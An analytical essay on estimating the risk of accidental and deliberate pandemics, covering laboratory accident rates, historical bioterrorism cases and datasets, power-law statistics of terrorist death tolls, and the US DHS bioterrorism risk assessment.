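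Few laboratory accidents lead to infection. *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) lists 361 confirmed exposures from 2016 to 2022, roughly 35 for every infection. In the United States, laboratories that handle the most strictly regulated pathogens filed 639 reports of releases between 2004 and 2010, most of them breaches inside the building. Eleven of the reports involved infections, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, 2013).

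How accidents get into a list can matter even more than how many it contains. Dhawan and colleagues collected 70 reported leaks since 1901, of which 56 (80%) led to cases in the community and 29 to deaths. That list overstates the chance that a leak will reach the public, because it consists largely of leaks that became known because they harmed outsiders. The eleven American infections come from routine reports to a regulator, and none spread to a second person. They are a much better guide to what usually happens, though most of the pathogens involved may spread poorly between people anyway.

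### Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate

In October 2014 the US government stopped funding new experiments that could make influenza or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses more transmissible or more harmful in mammals. *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) supported the pause and gave a sample calculation of the risk from influenza experiments. The calculation combined how often a worker becomes infected, how likely the infection is to spread worldwide, and how many people would then die.

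The American reports list eleven infections, four of them in laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest of four levels of containment. The reports cover an average of 292 laboratories over seven years, or 2,044 laboratory-years, which gives a rate of about 0.2% per laboratory-year. This is a minimum for level 3, because no separate count was available and the 2,044 also includes laboratories at levels 2 and 4.

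No such record exists for the chance of spread. One simulation of an infected worker gave 10 to 20%, and simpler models give 5 to 60%. The chance is well below 100% even for a very contagious disease, because the first few cases may happen to infect nobody. If each case infects two others on average, one common model gives a 50% chance that the outbreak dies out by luck, and that chance is higher if a few people cause most of the infections.

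chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year = 0.2% × (5% to 60%) ≈ 0.01% to 0.1%

To estimate deaths, they assume that the pandemic infects 24 to 38% of a world population of 7 billion, as past influenza pandemics did, and kills between 1% and 60% of those infected. The upper figure is the recorded death rate among people who caught H5N1 bird influenza. They report a range of 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths, but their own inputs give 17 million to 1.6 billion. The 2 million is probably a mistake for 20 million, since they then calculate at least 2,000 expected deaths per laboratory-year, and a 0.01% chance of 2 million deaths would give only 200. Their upper estimate is 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. Most of the width of the range comes from the death rate among the infected, which accident data do not measure.

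The infection rate is also less certain than it seems. Lipsitch and Inglesby give a second rate, from the laboratories of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, where staff had three accidental infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about 1% per full-time worker per year. At that rate, a laboratory with ten full-time workers would have an infection about every ten years, compared with every 500 years on the first figure. This fiftyfold gap may come partly from the dates, since the second record goes back to 1982. It also comes partly from the unit, because the amount of dangerous work in a laboratory-year can range from almost none to a great deal.

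### Fouchier's recalculation

Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam who ran some of these experiments, used the same American reports in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015). He concluded that his laboratory would cause an infection that spread to another person less than once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby's range implies a pandemic every 1,000 to 10,000 years of work in one laboratory. The estimates differ by a factor of about 40 million.

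He objected that the average laboratory is a poor reference class for his own. His staff work through gloves fitted to airtight cabinets, and in pairs when they handle animals. They also receive vaccinations, antiviral drugs after any suspected exposure, and quarantine. He assigned a number to each difference and multiplied the numbers together. The table breaks the gap down into his steps, with the first two reductions calculated from his figures.

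| Fouchier's change | Reduces the risk by a factor of | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Counts only infections with viruses (none, which he treats as fewer than one) | 4 | US reports |
| Counts people with access, ten in his laboratory against an average of 34 | 3.4 | US reports |
| Allows for better equipment, training and working in pairs | 10 | Assumption |
| Allows for vaccination of staff | 2.9 | Studies of seasonal influenza vaccine |
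| Allows for antiviral drugs after exposure | 5 | Clinical studies |
| Assumes that treated staff give off less virus | 100 | Assumption, with reference to studies |
| Assumes that quarantine cuts contacts from about 100 to one | 100 | Hospital policy |
| Assumes that the virus spreads less well in people | 2 | Assumption, from results in ferrets |

The first five changes make an infection about 2,000 times less likely, and the last three make onward spread 20,000 times less likely. Three round numbers (10, 100 and 100) account for a factor of 100,000, and without them the estimates would differ by a factor of about 400. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how well safeguards work, which the accident record was not designed to measure, and only a little about the record itself.

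Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, accepted that better laboratories deserve some credit but disputed nearly every step of Fouchier's calculation. Under the 3/N rule for events that have never occurred, the true infection rate could be three times the limit Fouchier used. They called his factor of 10 arbitrary. Many of the workers behind the original 0.2% figure already had vaccines and prompt treatment, so subtracting that benefit again counts it twice. They estimated that infectiousness would fall by a factor of 5 to 8, and only if someone detects the infection in time and the drugs work against the altered virus.

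Their best objection is that multiplying the safeguards' failure probabilities together assumes that the safeguards fail independently, but drugs after exposure and quarantine both depend on somebody noticing that something went wrong. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff sent material to other laboratories, wrongly believing that it was harmless or that it did not contain a dangerous strain of bird influenza. The first laboratory's precautions could not protect the people who received it.

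Suppose that one infection in twenty goes unnoticed and that the safeguards do nothing in those cases. Even if quarantine works perfectly in the other nineteen, the overall chance of spread is at least a twentieth of the original 5 to 60%, or 0.25 to 3%. That is a thousand times Fouchier's figure. The vaccine might still help a little in the unnoticed cases, but it would not reduce the chance of spread anywhere near a thousandfold.

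A recent simulation also suggests that isolation achieves far less than a hundredfold reduction. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (Cohen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) simulates 20 laboratory workers and 980 people living around them, with one worker infected by a virus resembling early COVID-19. Without routine testing, 42% of the simulated infections grew into outbreaks of 50 or more people within 100 days. Weekly tests with slow isolation cut this to 30%, and five good tests a week with faster isolation cut it to 12%, a 3.5-fold reduction. COVID-19 is hard to contain because people pass it on before they feel ill. Fouchier's laboratory would quarantine someone after a known exposure without waiting for a positive test, so his policy should work better than the simulated testing when staff notice the exposure, and worse when they do not.

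Fouchier's most direct evidence, that a decade of such experiments had produced no recorded infection, is weaker than it seems. Fourteen laboratories were doing related work on bird influenza by 2017. Even if all of them had run for ten years, 140 laboratory-years without an infection would be compatible with any rate up to about 2% per laboratory-year, ten times what Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed. That is too short a record to distinguish between the two estimates, let alone to support a figure of one in 33 billion years.

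Other analysts' estimates are much closer to Lipsitch and Inglesby's. The National Institutes of Health commissioned a risk assessment from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, as two Gryphon staff recall in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (Ritterson and Casagrande, 2017). *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) gives the result as a 0.002 to 0.1% chance per year that an accident in American research of this kind causes a global pandemic, and assumes that a quarter of the world's research is American. Cohen and colleagues cite a separate estimate by the biosecurity analyst Lynn Klotz for the fourteen bird influenza laboratories. He put the chance of a release into the community at about 0.3% per laboratory per year, and the chance of a pandemic at about 2.5% over five years. The table scales all four estimates to the world's research, using fourteen laboratories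 for Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate and for Fouchier's.

| Estimate | Chance of an accidental pandemic per year, worldwide | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby | 0.14% to 1.4% | 70 to 700 years |
| Klotz | 0.5% | 200 years |
| Gryphon Scientific | 0.008% to 0.4% | 250 to 12,500 years |
| Fouchier, if every laboratory matched his | Less than 0.00000005% | Over 2 billion years |

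Klotz's figure falls inside Lipsitch and Inglesby's range and just above Gryphon Scientific's, which covers more types of research. The three estimates are not fully independent, since all rely on a small number of recorded accidents, mostly in rich countries. Fouchier is probably right that the best laboratories are safer than average, perhaps by a factor of ten or more. But a risk estimate for the whole field depends mainly on the worse laboratories and on accidents nobody planned for.

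### From an accident to an attack

None of these calculations includes deliberate misuse. Lipsitch and Inglesby asked for a separate assessment of it, noting that scientists have used pathogens from their own laboratories to cause harm before. How much of the accident data such an assessment could borrow is easier to see with the risk split into parts:

epidemics per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt causes a first infection × chance that the infection spreads

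Accident records contain nothing equivalent to the number of attempted attacks. Accidents are an unintended by-product of ordinary work, so it makes sense to divide them by the amount of work, which can be estimated roughly from the number of laboratories. The United States had 1,362 level 3 laboratories in 2008, and there are thousands worldwide, but nobody knows the exact number. Level 4 laboratories are easier to count, with 38 around 2010 and 51 in 2023. An analyst can at least put limits on the amount of work, and can expect accidents to become more common as laboratories multiply. The number of people who would like to start an epidemic is unknown, and there is no reason for it to rise in step with the number of laboratories. Unlike accidents, attackers may also adapt to new defences.

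Insiders are the only group of potential attackers that anyone has counted. In 2010, 10,639 American workers had approved access to the most strictly regulated pathogens and toxins. Person-years of access are a sensible denominator for a rate of insider attacks, and records of theft and sabotage could in principle supply the numerator. But very few of these workers would ever want to cause an epidemic, and the count excludes anyone who would have to obtain a pathogen elsewhere.

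The middle term does not transfer well either. Laboratory accidents begin with skilled staff who already have the pathogen, a point most attackers would never reach. Most of the people infected in the nine Canadian cases were highly educated and had years of experience. An outsider would have to obtain a pathogen that spreads between people and then cause an infection with it, and could fail at either step. Accident rates do not measure how often people fail at these steps, because laboratory staff do not have to attempt them. Multiplying the number of would-be attackers by 0.2%, or by any other accident rate, would therefore produce a meaningless number.

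The chance that an infection spreads transfers much better from accidents to deliberate misuse. Once the first person is ill, the disease passes to others in the same way whether the release was accidental or intended. The range of 5 to 60% was calculated for influenza, and a pathogen that spreads poorly would fall below it. Actual escapes do little to narrow the range. Six documented SARS infections in laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and China in 2003 and 2004 led to no large epidemic, but that record is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any chance up to about 39%.

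An attack could still differ from an accident at this stage, because an attacker can choose the time and place and has no reason to report the first case. An accident usually starts with one person, whose employer knows which pathogens are in the building. Most of Fouchier's reductions would not apply to an attack, because the victims would not have had the laboratory's vaccine and nobody would quarantine them in advance. An attack might also infect several people at once. If each infection had an independent 10% chance of starting an epidemic, five infections would have a 41% chance of starting at least one. An estimate for attacks is therefore better based on the chance per infection than the chance per accident, with no discount for laboratory precautions.

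Gryphon Scientific judged the risk from deliberate misuse to be about as serious as the risk from accidents, so *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* doubled the accident figure to include both. The multiplier is a judgement, and nothing in the accident data supports choosing two over 1.01 or 50. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (2022), a catalogue, is more cautious, and describes the accident risk as "clear but small" and the risk from biological weapons as "hard-to-quantify". Doubling also implies that the risk of attack rises and falls with the amount of research. That is plausible for theft, for insiders and for attackers who rely on published results. It would be wrong for attackers with another source, because closing these laboratories would end the accidents in them but would not stop those attackers.

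## Terrorist attacks as a guide to how often attacks occur and how many they kill

Terrorist attacks, unlike laboratory accidents, are meant to do harm. Records of them show how often attacks occur and the distribution of their death tolls, and statisticians have used both to estimate the odds of very large attacks. But only a tiny share of the recorded attacks were biological, and none of those started an epidemic.

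### Three biological attackers

In September 1984 members of the Rajneeshees, a religious cult with a large commune in rural Oregon, poisoned restaurant food in the town of The Dalles to make residents too ill to vote in a coming election. About 751 people fell ill and some 45 went to hospital, but nobody died. Health officials at first blamed poor hygiene among restaurant staff, and did not learn of the poisoning until about a year later, when the cult was breaking up. In *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes*, Carus (1998) looked for every illicit use of biological agents in the twentieth century and found no other terrorist attack that verifiably made anyone ill.

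Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that Ord uses as his main example, wanted to commit mass murder as part of a plan to take control of Japan, whereas the Rajneeshees were not trying to kill people. Its members included scientists, some of them microbiologists, and Carus compares its resources to those of some governments. In the early 1990s the cult tried several times to attack people with biological agents, but Carus found no evidence that it ever produced one. It did produce nerve gas, which killed people in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Hardly anyone outside the cult knew about the biological attempts until police investigated the subway attack.

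In the autumn of 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and two senators. Twenty-two people fell ill and five died. The US Department of Justice concluded in 2010 that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an army scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines. He had killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. A panel of the US National Academy of Sciences later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. The sender's aim is also uncertain, but some of the letters announced that they contained anthrax, which someone seeking as many deaths as possible would probably not have done.

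If the Justice Department was right, a single employee, Ivins, killed more people with a biological agent than a rich cult with its own scientists did. Ivins had years of relevant experience and legitimate access. Aum had neither, and its money and determination did not make up for that. As far as anyone knows, none of the three attackers released a disease that spreads easily from person to person, so even complete success would probably not have started an epidemic.

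### Counting attacks and plots

Carus used open sources to investigate 269 cases in which somebody allegedly used, acquired, threatened to use or took an interest in a biological agent between 1900 and 2000. Twenty of them concerned secret use by governments. Of the rest, he could confirm 180:

| What the person or group did | Terrorists | Criminals | Unclear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made a threat or hoax | 13 | 29 | 95 | 137 |
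| Showed interest only | 6 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Acquired an agent without using it | 3 | 7 | 2 | 12 |
| Acquired and used an agent | 5 | 16 | 0 | 21 |
| All confirmed cases | 27 | 56 | 97 | 180 |

Three-quarters of the confirmed cases were threats or hoaxes. The five terrorist users were the Rajneeshees, Aum Shinrikyo, the Polish resistance in World War II, the Mau Mau movement in colonial Kenya, which the British blamed for poisoning cattle, and a group that dumped contaminated soil outside a British research centre as a protest. A Polish official claimed that the resistance had killed 200 Germans, but nobody has confirmed it. Biological terrorism therefore caused no confirmed deaths in the century the list covers, which ended the year before the deadly anthrax letters.

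The University of Maryland keeps a more recent database, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear plots by groups and individuals with an ideological motive. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, counts 593 events in it from 1990 to 2024, of which 284 were attempted or completed attacks. Chemicals were involved in 83.5% of the attacks and biological agents in 28, or fewer than one a year. At least 65 attacks were fatal, and the known deaths total 546, or about 16 a year.

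Ordinary terrorism kills far more people. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) used a general database with 9,101 deadly attacks between 1968 and mid-2006. These attacks killed 4.35 people each on average, which comes to about 40,000 deaths, or roughly 1,000 a year.

Carus found five terrorist users in a century, while Binder found 28 biological attacks in 35 years. Much of the difference probably comes from how they counted. Carus counts Aum Shinrikyo as one case, but the Maryland database lists each of its attacks separately. Both methods are valid, but an analyst who takes a base rate from one list and a chance of success from the other will get a meaningless answer. Even when counted separately, Aum's attempts were far from independent, since the same people were making the same mistakes.

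Both lists leave out an unknown number of plots. The Maryland database includes 309 events that never became attacks, because the police intervened, the plotters gave up or something else went wrong. Binder knows of 32 plots that the plotters abandoned, and in 12 cases they then planned a conventional attack. He suspects that other bombers and gunmen considered chemical or biological weapons first, without anyone finding out. A failed biological attack is especially easy to miss, because it may leave no victims and no visible damage. Nobody would have known about Aum's failed biological attacks if its use of nerve gas had not led the police to investigate.

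Reporting also varies between countries. The United States has 21% of the events in the Maryland database. It also dominates a companion list of attackers, which Binder attributes largely to its relatively open courts. The database has 24 events from China over 35 years, and 22 of those come from one government announcement about one group in 1998.

The main database leaves out purely criminal attacks, though these can be just as deadly. In the companion list of 541 individual attackers and plotters, twelve people each killed at least five others, for a total of 203 deaths, and all twelve had a criminal motive. Estimates of what a person acting alone can do should therefore include criminal attacks. The list is less useful for judging how much education an attacker needs, because the education level is unknown for 393 of the 541.

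The lists include too few failures and, unless somebody checks them carefully, too many reported attacks. Carus could substantiate only half of the 54 cases in which sources linked terrorists to biological agents. Carus (2015) adds in a later review, *The History of Biological Weapons Use*, that some supposed uses never took place.

The trend since the 1990s has not matched what experts then expected. Nineteen of Carus's 27 terrorist cases occurred in that decade, and he thought it increasingly likely that some group would become able to cause mass casualties. He also reports that US officials told senators in 1998 that an attack was highly likely within ten years. The anthrax letters came three years later, so the officials were arguably right, but nobody has since caused mass casualties with a biological agent. The number of events in the Maryland database has generally declined since about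 2000, and 2017 was the last year with more than ten. Since 2011, every biological attack or attempt in the database has involved a toxin, a poison from a living organism that cannot spread from one victim to the next.

### State weapons programmes

Governments have had far greater resources than any terrorist group. The United States had several agents ready for use against crops before it ended its offensive programme in 1969, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons. Japan used biological weapons against Chinese towns in World War II, and estimates of the deaths range from thousands to hundreds of thousands. The evidence is thin because governments hid what they did. Carus (2017), in *A Century of Biological-Weapons Programs (1915-2015)*, checked the sources behind experts' lists of known and suspected programmes and concluded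 that eighteen of the listed countries had never had one. But the programmes that did exist show that money, staff and years of work can overcome the obstacles that defeated Aum. They are a poor guide to how often terrorists will attack, because governments have to weigh retaliation and military usefulness, while a cult that hopes for the end of the world does not.

### Skill and motive

Sceptics think the main reasons for the low number of attacks will last. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has studied the Soviet and American weapons programmes, argues that the necessary skills come from long practice in stable teams and are hard to learn from documents. Secrecy makes them harder to acquire, because a hidden group cannot easily recruit specialists or ask outsiders for help. Binder finds that the people in the Maryland database generally lack significant chemical or biological skills, and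 that sophisticated biological work is extremely rare and limited to criminals with inside access.

John Parachini, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, puts more weight on motive. Most terrorist groups have shown little interest in such weapons because guns and bombs serve their purposes well enough. Terrorists often don't aim to cause mass death. Jansen, Breeveld and colleagues (2014), in *Biological warfare, bioterrorism, and biocrime*, note that bioterrorists can succeed by causing disruption and panic, regardless of the number of casualties. Mass murder was a known aim in at most four of Carus's 27 confirmed terrorist cases. In one of those four, a group called R.I.S.E. wanted to kill most people so that humanity could start again.

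In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) apply the argument about skill to artificial intelligence. They reviewed experiments on uplift, which is how much more likely a person is to succeed with an AI system than with other tools. In one, researchers at RAND had 45 people in groups write plans for a biological attack, some using only the internet and others using a chatbot as well. In another, OpenAI tested 50 people with biology doctorates and 50 students. Chatbots gave no statistically significant benefit in either experiment. Peppin and colleagues add that an attacker with a plan still needs materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the skills and access required.

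These experiments only weakly support the claim that the barriers will last. A study of 45 people could easily miss a moderate effect, and the AI systems in the review, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, are now several generations old. Peppin and colleagues limited their conclusion to the systems of the time. They also point out that success at a planning exercise does not show success in a laboratory. This point depends less on which systems were tested, but it also means the experiments did not measure how much a chatbot would help in a laboratory.

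Other analysts doubt that past failures are a good guide to the future. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and his colleagues interviewed imprisoned members of Aum Shinrikyo for a 2011 study. The researchers compared living with such groups to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are empty but some may be loaded. The biosecurity scholar Gregory Koblentz has also warned against treating failure with old technology as evidence about new technology. An attacker in 1993 had to work with the equipment, published knowledge and trained people available then, and all three have improved a great deal.

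The sceptics better explain why there have been so few attacks, but their explanation does not guarantee that attacks will stay rare. Carus concluded that the handful of groups that wanted mass murder were held back by a lack of capability, which may not last. Everyone else would still be restrained by a lack of motive. But if many more people gained the skill to kill on that scale, the number who also wanted to could quickly grow larger than ever before, even if they were only a small fraction of those with the skill and terrorists in general remained uninterested.

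### Fifty years without an epidemic

The absence of any terrorist-caused epidemic is itself evidence about the rate. If such epidemics occur independently at a constant rate, then:

chance of no epidemic in T years = e^(−rate × T)

Over 50 years at a rate of 1% a year, this gives e^(−0.5), or 61%. The table compares three possible rates. The third column shows how likely each rate is given the record, if all three were equally likely beforehand and each is weighted by how probable it makes the record. The last column counts only the past ten years.

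| True rate per year | Chance of no epidemic in 50 years | Probability of this rate after 50 quiet years | Chance of no epidemic in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 93% | 53% | 99% |
| 1% | 61% | 35% | 90% |
| 3% | 22% | 13% | 74% |

Under the 3/N rule, 50 quiet years are compatible with any rate up to about 6% a year. They are some evidence against a rate of 3%, but they barely separate 0.15% from 1%. Someone who started out thinking those two rates equally likely should now favour the lower one by about 60 to 40, and it would take about 350 quiet years to favour it by 20 to 1. Telling the two apart matters because the higher rate implies nearly seven times as many expected deaths.

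Even this limited conclusion assumes that all 50 years were alike. If attackers could not realistically have caused an epidemic until ten years ago, only those ten years are informative, and a rate of 3% a year would have had a 74% chance of producing no such epidemics in that time. Someone who believes that attackers have had the means since the 1970s can instead count every year, and perhaps argue that better disease surveillance makes the next 50 years safer.

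Counting attempts instead of years does not help much either. The 28 biological attacks in the Maryland database caused no epidemic. If each had been an independent attempt to cause one, their failure would be compatible with any chance of success up to about 10% per attempt. But most of them were probably not attempts to cause an epidemic. About half of the biological plots and attacks in the database involved toxins, which do not spread between people, and anthrax, another common choice, does not normally do so either. Almost no known attempts involved a disease that could have caused a large epidemic, so there is almost no data on how often such attempts fail.

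There are therefore two possible explanations for the years without a deliberate epidemic. People may have seriously tried to start one and failed, in which case new technology is the main worry. Or hardly anyone may have tried, in which case a change in motive could be as dangerous as new technology.

### The power law in terrorist attacks

Attacks with ordinary weapons are common enough for statisticians to study their death tolls directly. Clauset and colleagues found that the tolls follow a power law, at least above a dozen deaths. Their reported exponent, α = 2.38, describes the probability of an exact death toll. The probability of at least x deaths is proportional to x^(−(α − 1)), so the exponent to compare with the pandemic exponents is about −1.4.

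A statistical pattern like this can exist even if nobody can predict individual attacks. The researchers took an existing model that used political and economic factors to predict how many attacks a country would suffer, and tried to predict deaths with it. The factors that predicted how often attacks occurred did not help predict how many people they killed. The model predicted fewer than 10 deaths for every attack, but the deadliest attack in the data, in New York on 11 September 2001, killed 2,749 people.

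Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, asked whether an attack that large should have been a surprise. It killed nearly six times as many people as the next largest in their database, a coordinated truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, in 2007, which killed about 500. They used 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007, of which 994 killed ten or more people. A simple version of their calculation goes as follows:

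share of these 994 attacks that kill at least 2,749 = (2,749 ÷ 10)^(−1.4) ≈ 1 in 2,600

expected number in 40 years = 994 ÷ 2,600 ≈ 0.38

chance of at least one = 1 − e^(−0.38) ≈ 32%

Their full method allows for uncertainty about the curve. They first removed the New York attack from the data so it could not influence the estimate of its own probability. They then drew 10,000 random samples from the remaining attacks, fitted a curve to each and averaged the results. The power law gave a chance of 30%, or 35% when they also let the starting point of the curve vary. Two other curves that fitted about equally well gave 19% and 11%. The attack was not a freak event by any of these estimates. A second database, with a broader definition of terrorism, gave 53%, but with a 90% interval from 12% to 85%.

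The method is much less certain as a forecast, because the number of attacks can change quickly. Clauset and Woodard estimated a 19 to 46% chance of another attack of that size between 2012 and 2021 if deadly attacks continued at about 2,000 a year. The chance was 4 to 12% with 400 attacks a year and 64 to 94% with 10,000. No attack that large occurred in those ten years, but this barely tests the forecast, because the chance of no such attack was already 54 to 81% in the middle scenario.

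The approach treats every attack as an independent draw from a single unchanging distribution. Paddock (2013), in *Editorial*, reports that other statisticians questioned this assumption when they discussed the paper. *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009) gives some support for their doubts. It notes that the power law still holds when researchers separate attacks by weapon, but not when they separate them by region or tactic, so the worldwide curve may be a blend of several different ones. Clauset and Woodard accept that the assumption cannot be strictly true, but argue that it works well enough for the whole world over several decades. They also point out that their data contain only attacks that the authorities failed to stop, so the estimates assume that prevention stays about as good as it was.

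They also estimated the chance for each type of weapon separately. The chance of a chemical or biological attack as deadly as the one in New York was 2.3% over the 40 years, with a 90% interval from zero to 8.5%. The tail for these weapons is heavier, but the attacks are so rare that an equally deadly attack with explosives is still much more likely, at 37%.

### An attack a thousand times deadlier

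An attack a thousand times as deadly as the one in New York would kill about 2.7 million people. If the power law continued that far, such attacks would be rarer by a factor of:

1,000^1.4 ≈ 16,000

The simple calculation above gives one attack the size of New York's about every 105 years, so one a thousand times larger would come about every 1.7 million years. Repeating the sum with the pandemic exponents gives completely different answers:

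| Record | Exceedance exponent | How much rarer an event 1,000 times as large would be |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in terrorist attacks (Clauset and Woodard) | −1.4 | 16,000 times |
| The same, from their second database | −1.9 | 540,000 times |
| Intensity of natural epidemics (Marani and colleagues) | −0.71 | 135 times |
| Total deaths in natural epidemics (Cirillo and Taleb) | −0.62 | 72 times |

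Cirillo and Taleb's exponent is the better comparison, because it also describes total deaths. Either pandemic exponent makes very large events, relative to smaller ones, more than a hundred times as common as the main terrorism exponent does. In the terrorism data, attacks ten times as deadly are about 25 times rarer, so they contribute only 40% as much to expected deaths. Most victims of terrorism die in fairly small attacks, while most of the expected deaths from epidemics come from the largest epidemics.

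Clauset and colleagues fit a separate curve to chemical and biological attacks. Its exceedance exponent is −0.5, so an event a thousand times larger would be only about 32 times rarer. The curve's resemblance to a pandemic curve means little, because the fit uses only 19 attacks and counts injuries as well as deaths. One of the 19 is the Tokyo subway attack, and the researchers themselves call its casualty figure of 5,012 too high. None of the attacks caused an epidemic, so the curve cannot show how deadly one would be.

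The extrapolation would not hold for a contagious weapon, because the number of victims would depend little on the attacker's effort. A bomb kills only people within its reach, so to kill ten times as many, attackers need a much larger bomb, a denser crowd or more bombs. That usually means more money, more accomplices and a greater chance that the police find out. No bomb that terrorists have used could kill 2.7 million people, so for bombs even an estimate of one attack in 1.7 million years is probably too high. In an epidemic, the attacker only has to infect the first few people, and almost all the victims catch the disease from somebody else.

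The death tolls of conventional attacks contain no information about this second process. A sensible model needs a separate curve for each:

share of attacks that kill at least x = (share that are conventional × chance that a conventional attack kills x) + (share that start epidemics × chance that an epidemic kills x)

The terrorism curve implies that about one deadly attack in 550 million would kill 2.7 million people. On Marani and colleagues' curve for epidemics, 2.6% of epidemics are at least as intense as COVID-19, which at today's population means about 2.6 million deaths a year. If only one deadly attack in a million started an epidemic, and those epidemics followed the same curve, attacks that kill millions would happen about 14 times as often as the terrorism curve implies, and almost all of them would involve epidemics. Deliberate epidemics may not follow that curve, however.

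The figure of one in a million is invented, and the data are compatible with much larger ones. None of the 13,274 deadly attacks in Clauset and Woodard's database started an epidemic, so by the 3/N rule the share of deadly attacks that do could be as high as about one in 4,400. At that share, attacks that kill millions would be more than 3,000 times as common as the terrorism curve implies.

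## The US bioterrorism risk assessment and the problem of attackers who adapt

When there are no historical data from which to estimate a probability, analysts can ask experts for one. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) did this on a large scale for its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, completed in 2006. A 2004 presidential directive had required the department to assess biological threats every two years. The assessment started a long dispute over whether an attacker's decisions can have probabilities in the same sense as earthquakes and equipment failures.

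### An event tree for terrorism

The department borrowed its method, probabilistic risk assessment, from the nuclear industry. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, describes the aim as working out what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. Engineers begin with an initiating event, such as a burst pipe, and draw the ways the plant might respond as an event tree. Each fork is a question, such as whether a backup pump starts, and each branch has a probability. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of that sequence of events.

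A very small tree for terrorism, with invented numbers, might include this path:

chance per year = 10% (someone attempts an attack) × 20% (they obtain the agent) × 25% (the attack works) = 0.5%

expected annual deaths = 0.5% × 10,000 deaths = 50

The analyst repeats this for every path and adds up the results.

The real tree was far larger. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) describes a tree that ran from the terrorists' decision to attack through to the casualties. It covered 28 biological agents, 27 natural and one engineered. Dozens of experts on biological weapons supplied the probabilities, and computer simulations supplied the consequences. Only six of the agents were contagious, according to DHS (2008), so most of the assessment concerned attacks that could not start an epidemic.

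The department reported relative risk, setting the total risk from all agents to 100 and giving each agent's share, because White House officials wanted to know which agents to prioritise. Shares can mislead even for that purpose. If two agents account for 60% and 40% of the total, and a new vaccine halves the risk from the first, the shares become 43% and 57%. The second agent then looks more dangerous than before, although its risk has not changed. The shares would also be the same whether the total was ten expected deaths a year or ten thousand, so they cannot be used to derive a base rate.

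### The 2008 review

DHS had asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review the method. Parnell chaired the review committee, and his co-authors were all members. Their main objection was that experts had assigned probabilities to terrorists' choices in the same way they would to an earthquake. They gave the example of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Experts would have thought it unlikely that al-Qaeda would choose the World Trade Center, and unlikely that it would use aircraft as weapons. Multiplying these small probabilities by the number of deaths would have given a tiny risk, which officials would have dismissed.

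This illustration is not quite fair, because a tiny risk for one scenario is no mistake if the tree contains thousands of scenarios and the analyst adds them all up. The total is wrong if the experts overlook that attackers prefer some plans to others. Suppose terrorists have ten possible plans, nine that would kill 10 people each and one that would kill 1,000. Experts who consider all ten equally likely will expect an attack to kill 109 people on average. But if the terrorists can tell which plan is deadliest and want to kill as many people as possible, they will choose the one that kills 1,000.

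The committee therefore wanted the analysis to calculate the probability of a terrorist's choice instead of taking it as an input. The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) also lists mathematical mistakes that corrupted the results, and models much more detailed than the data could support. Parnell and colleagues add that the disease simulations needed input values that nobody had measured, which made the results look more precise than they were. The committee recommended simpler disease models, absolute risks instead of shares, and estimates of economic, environmental and agricultural losses. It also said the department should not base decisions on the assessment until the defects were fixed.

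In a long response to a draft of the review, DHS said it had found only one real mathematical error, in a formula for the number of attacks before the authorities intervene. It said the error changed absolute risk by a factor of two but did not affect the shares of risk. It also accused the committee of criticising a disease model planned for 2008 instead of the one in the 2006 assessment. Part of the committee's criticism closely matched an email from Marc Lipsitch, who later worked with Inglesby on the estimate of laboratory accident risk. Lipsitch had attended part of one presentation and noted that he had spent only an hour on the subject. DHS's complaints weaken the claim of widespread errors, but the assessment was classified, so few outsiders could check either side.

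The department answered the main objection by saying that intelligence analysts had already considered terrorists' aims and reasoning when they gave their probabilities. Stephen Pollock, a member of the committee, had agreed at a meeting that this was possible. An analyst who expects terrorists to choose the deadliest of ten plans can give that plan a high probability. But the probability doesn't show the reasoning behind it, so nobody else can check that reasoning or work out how the probability would change after the government adds a new defence.

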